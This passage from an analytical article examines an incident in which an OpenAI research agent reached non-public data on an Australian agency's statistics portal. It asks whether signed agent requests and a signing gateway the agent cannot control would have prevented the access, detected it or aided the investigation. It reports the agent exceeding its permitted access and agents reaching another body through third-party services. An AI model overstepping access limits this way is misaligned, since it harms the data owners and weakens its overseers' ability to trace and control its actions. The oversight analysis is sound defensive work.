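| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | A little, because its staff could have searched their logs for OpenAI's name |

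The government found out 83 days after the access. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI hadn't recorded the incident, and for the other 29 it knew but hadn't told the agency. A signature couldn't have shortened those 29 days unless the agency had already found the visit on its own. That seems unlikely, since Information Age reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

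The signature wouldn't have stopped the agent either. The portal exists to publish statistics, so the agency might well have admitted a research agent that identified itself as OpenAI's. The visit was improper because of what the agent did after it arrived. The most useful rule would have been an alert whenever a signed agent reached something that wasn't public, but an agency that could detect this for signed agents could set the same alert for all visitors.

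A signature would have been useful after the discovery. The agency spent days reviewing its logs to check that the model's activity was limited to what OpenAI had described. If the requests had been signed, it could have searched the logs for one address and had independent evidence of which visits were OpenAI's. Other website owners could have run the same search without waiting for a notice from OpenAI, which has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Signatures would also have made Wikimedia's investigation much easier.

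OpenAI already has the technology to sign its agents' requests. Its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that this product's browser signs its requests and gives chatgpt.com as its address. For internal research, OpenAI would need a separate address so that websites could tell an experimental model from a customer's assistant. It would also have to accept that websites which refuse its agents would refuse its experimental models too, leaving them fewer pages to practise on.

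The signature would have to come from somewhere the agent can't control. If the agent's own software held the key, a misbehaving agent might leave the signature off or use the key for something else. A laboratory could instead send all outgoing traffic through a gateway, a separate machine that holds the key and signs each request as it leaves. The gateway would need to open the encrypted connection to add the signature headers, and the laboratory would have to block every other route to the internet. The gateway could also record every website the agents contacted, even if it signed nothing. That record might have helped OpenAI find the Medicare visit before August.

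Even then, some requests would arrive without OpenAI's name. IT-Online reports that OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing and download services to collect statistics from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's gateway would have signed the request to the service, but the service would then have made its own request to the institute, with its own signature or none. The institute would have had to ask the service who its customer was.
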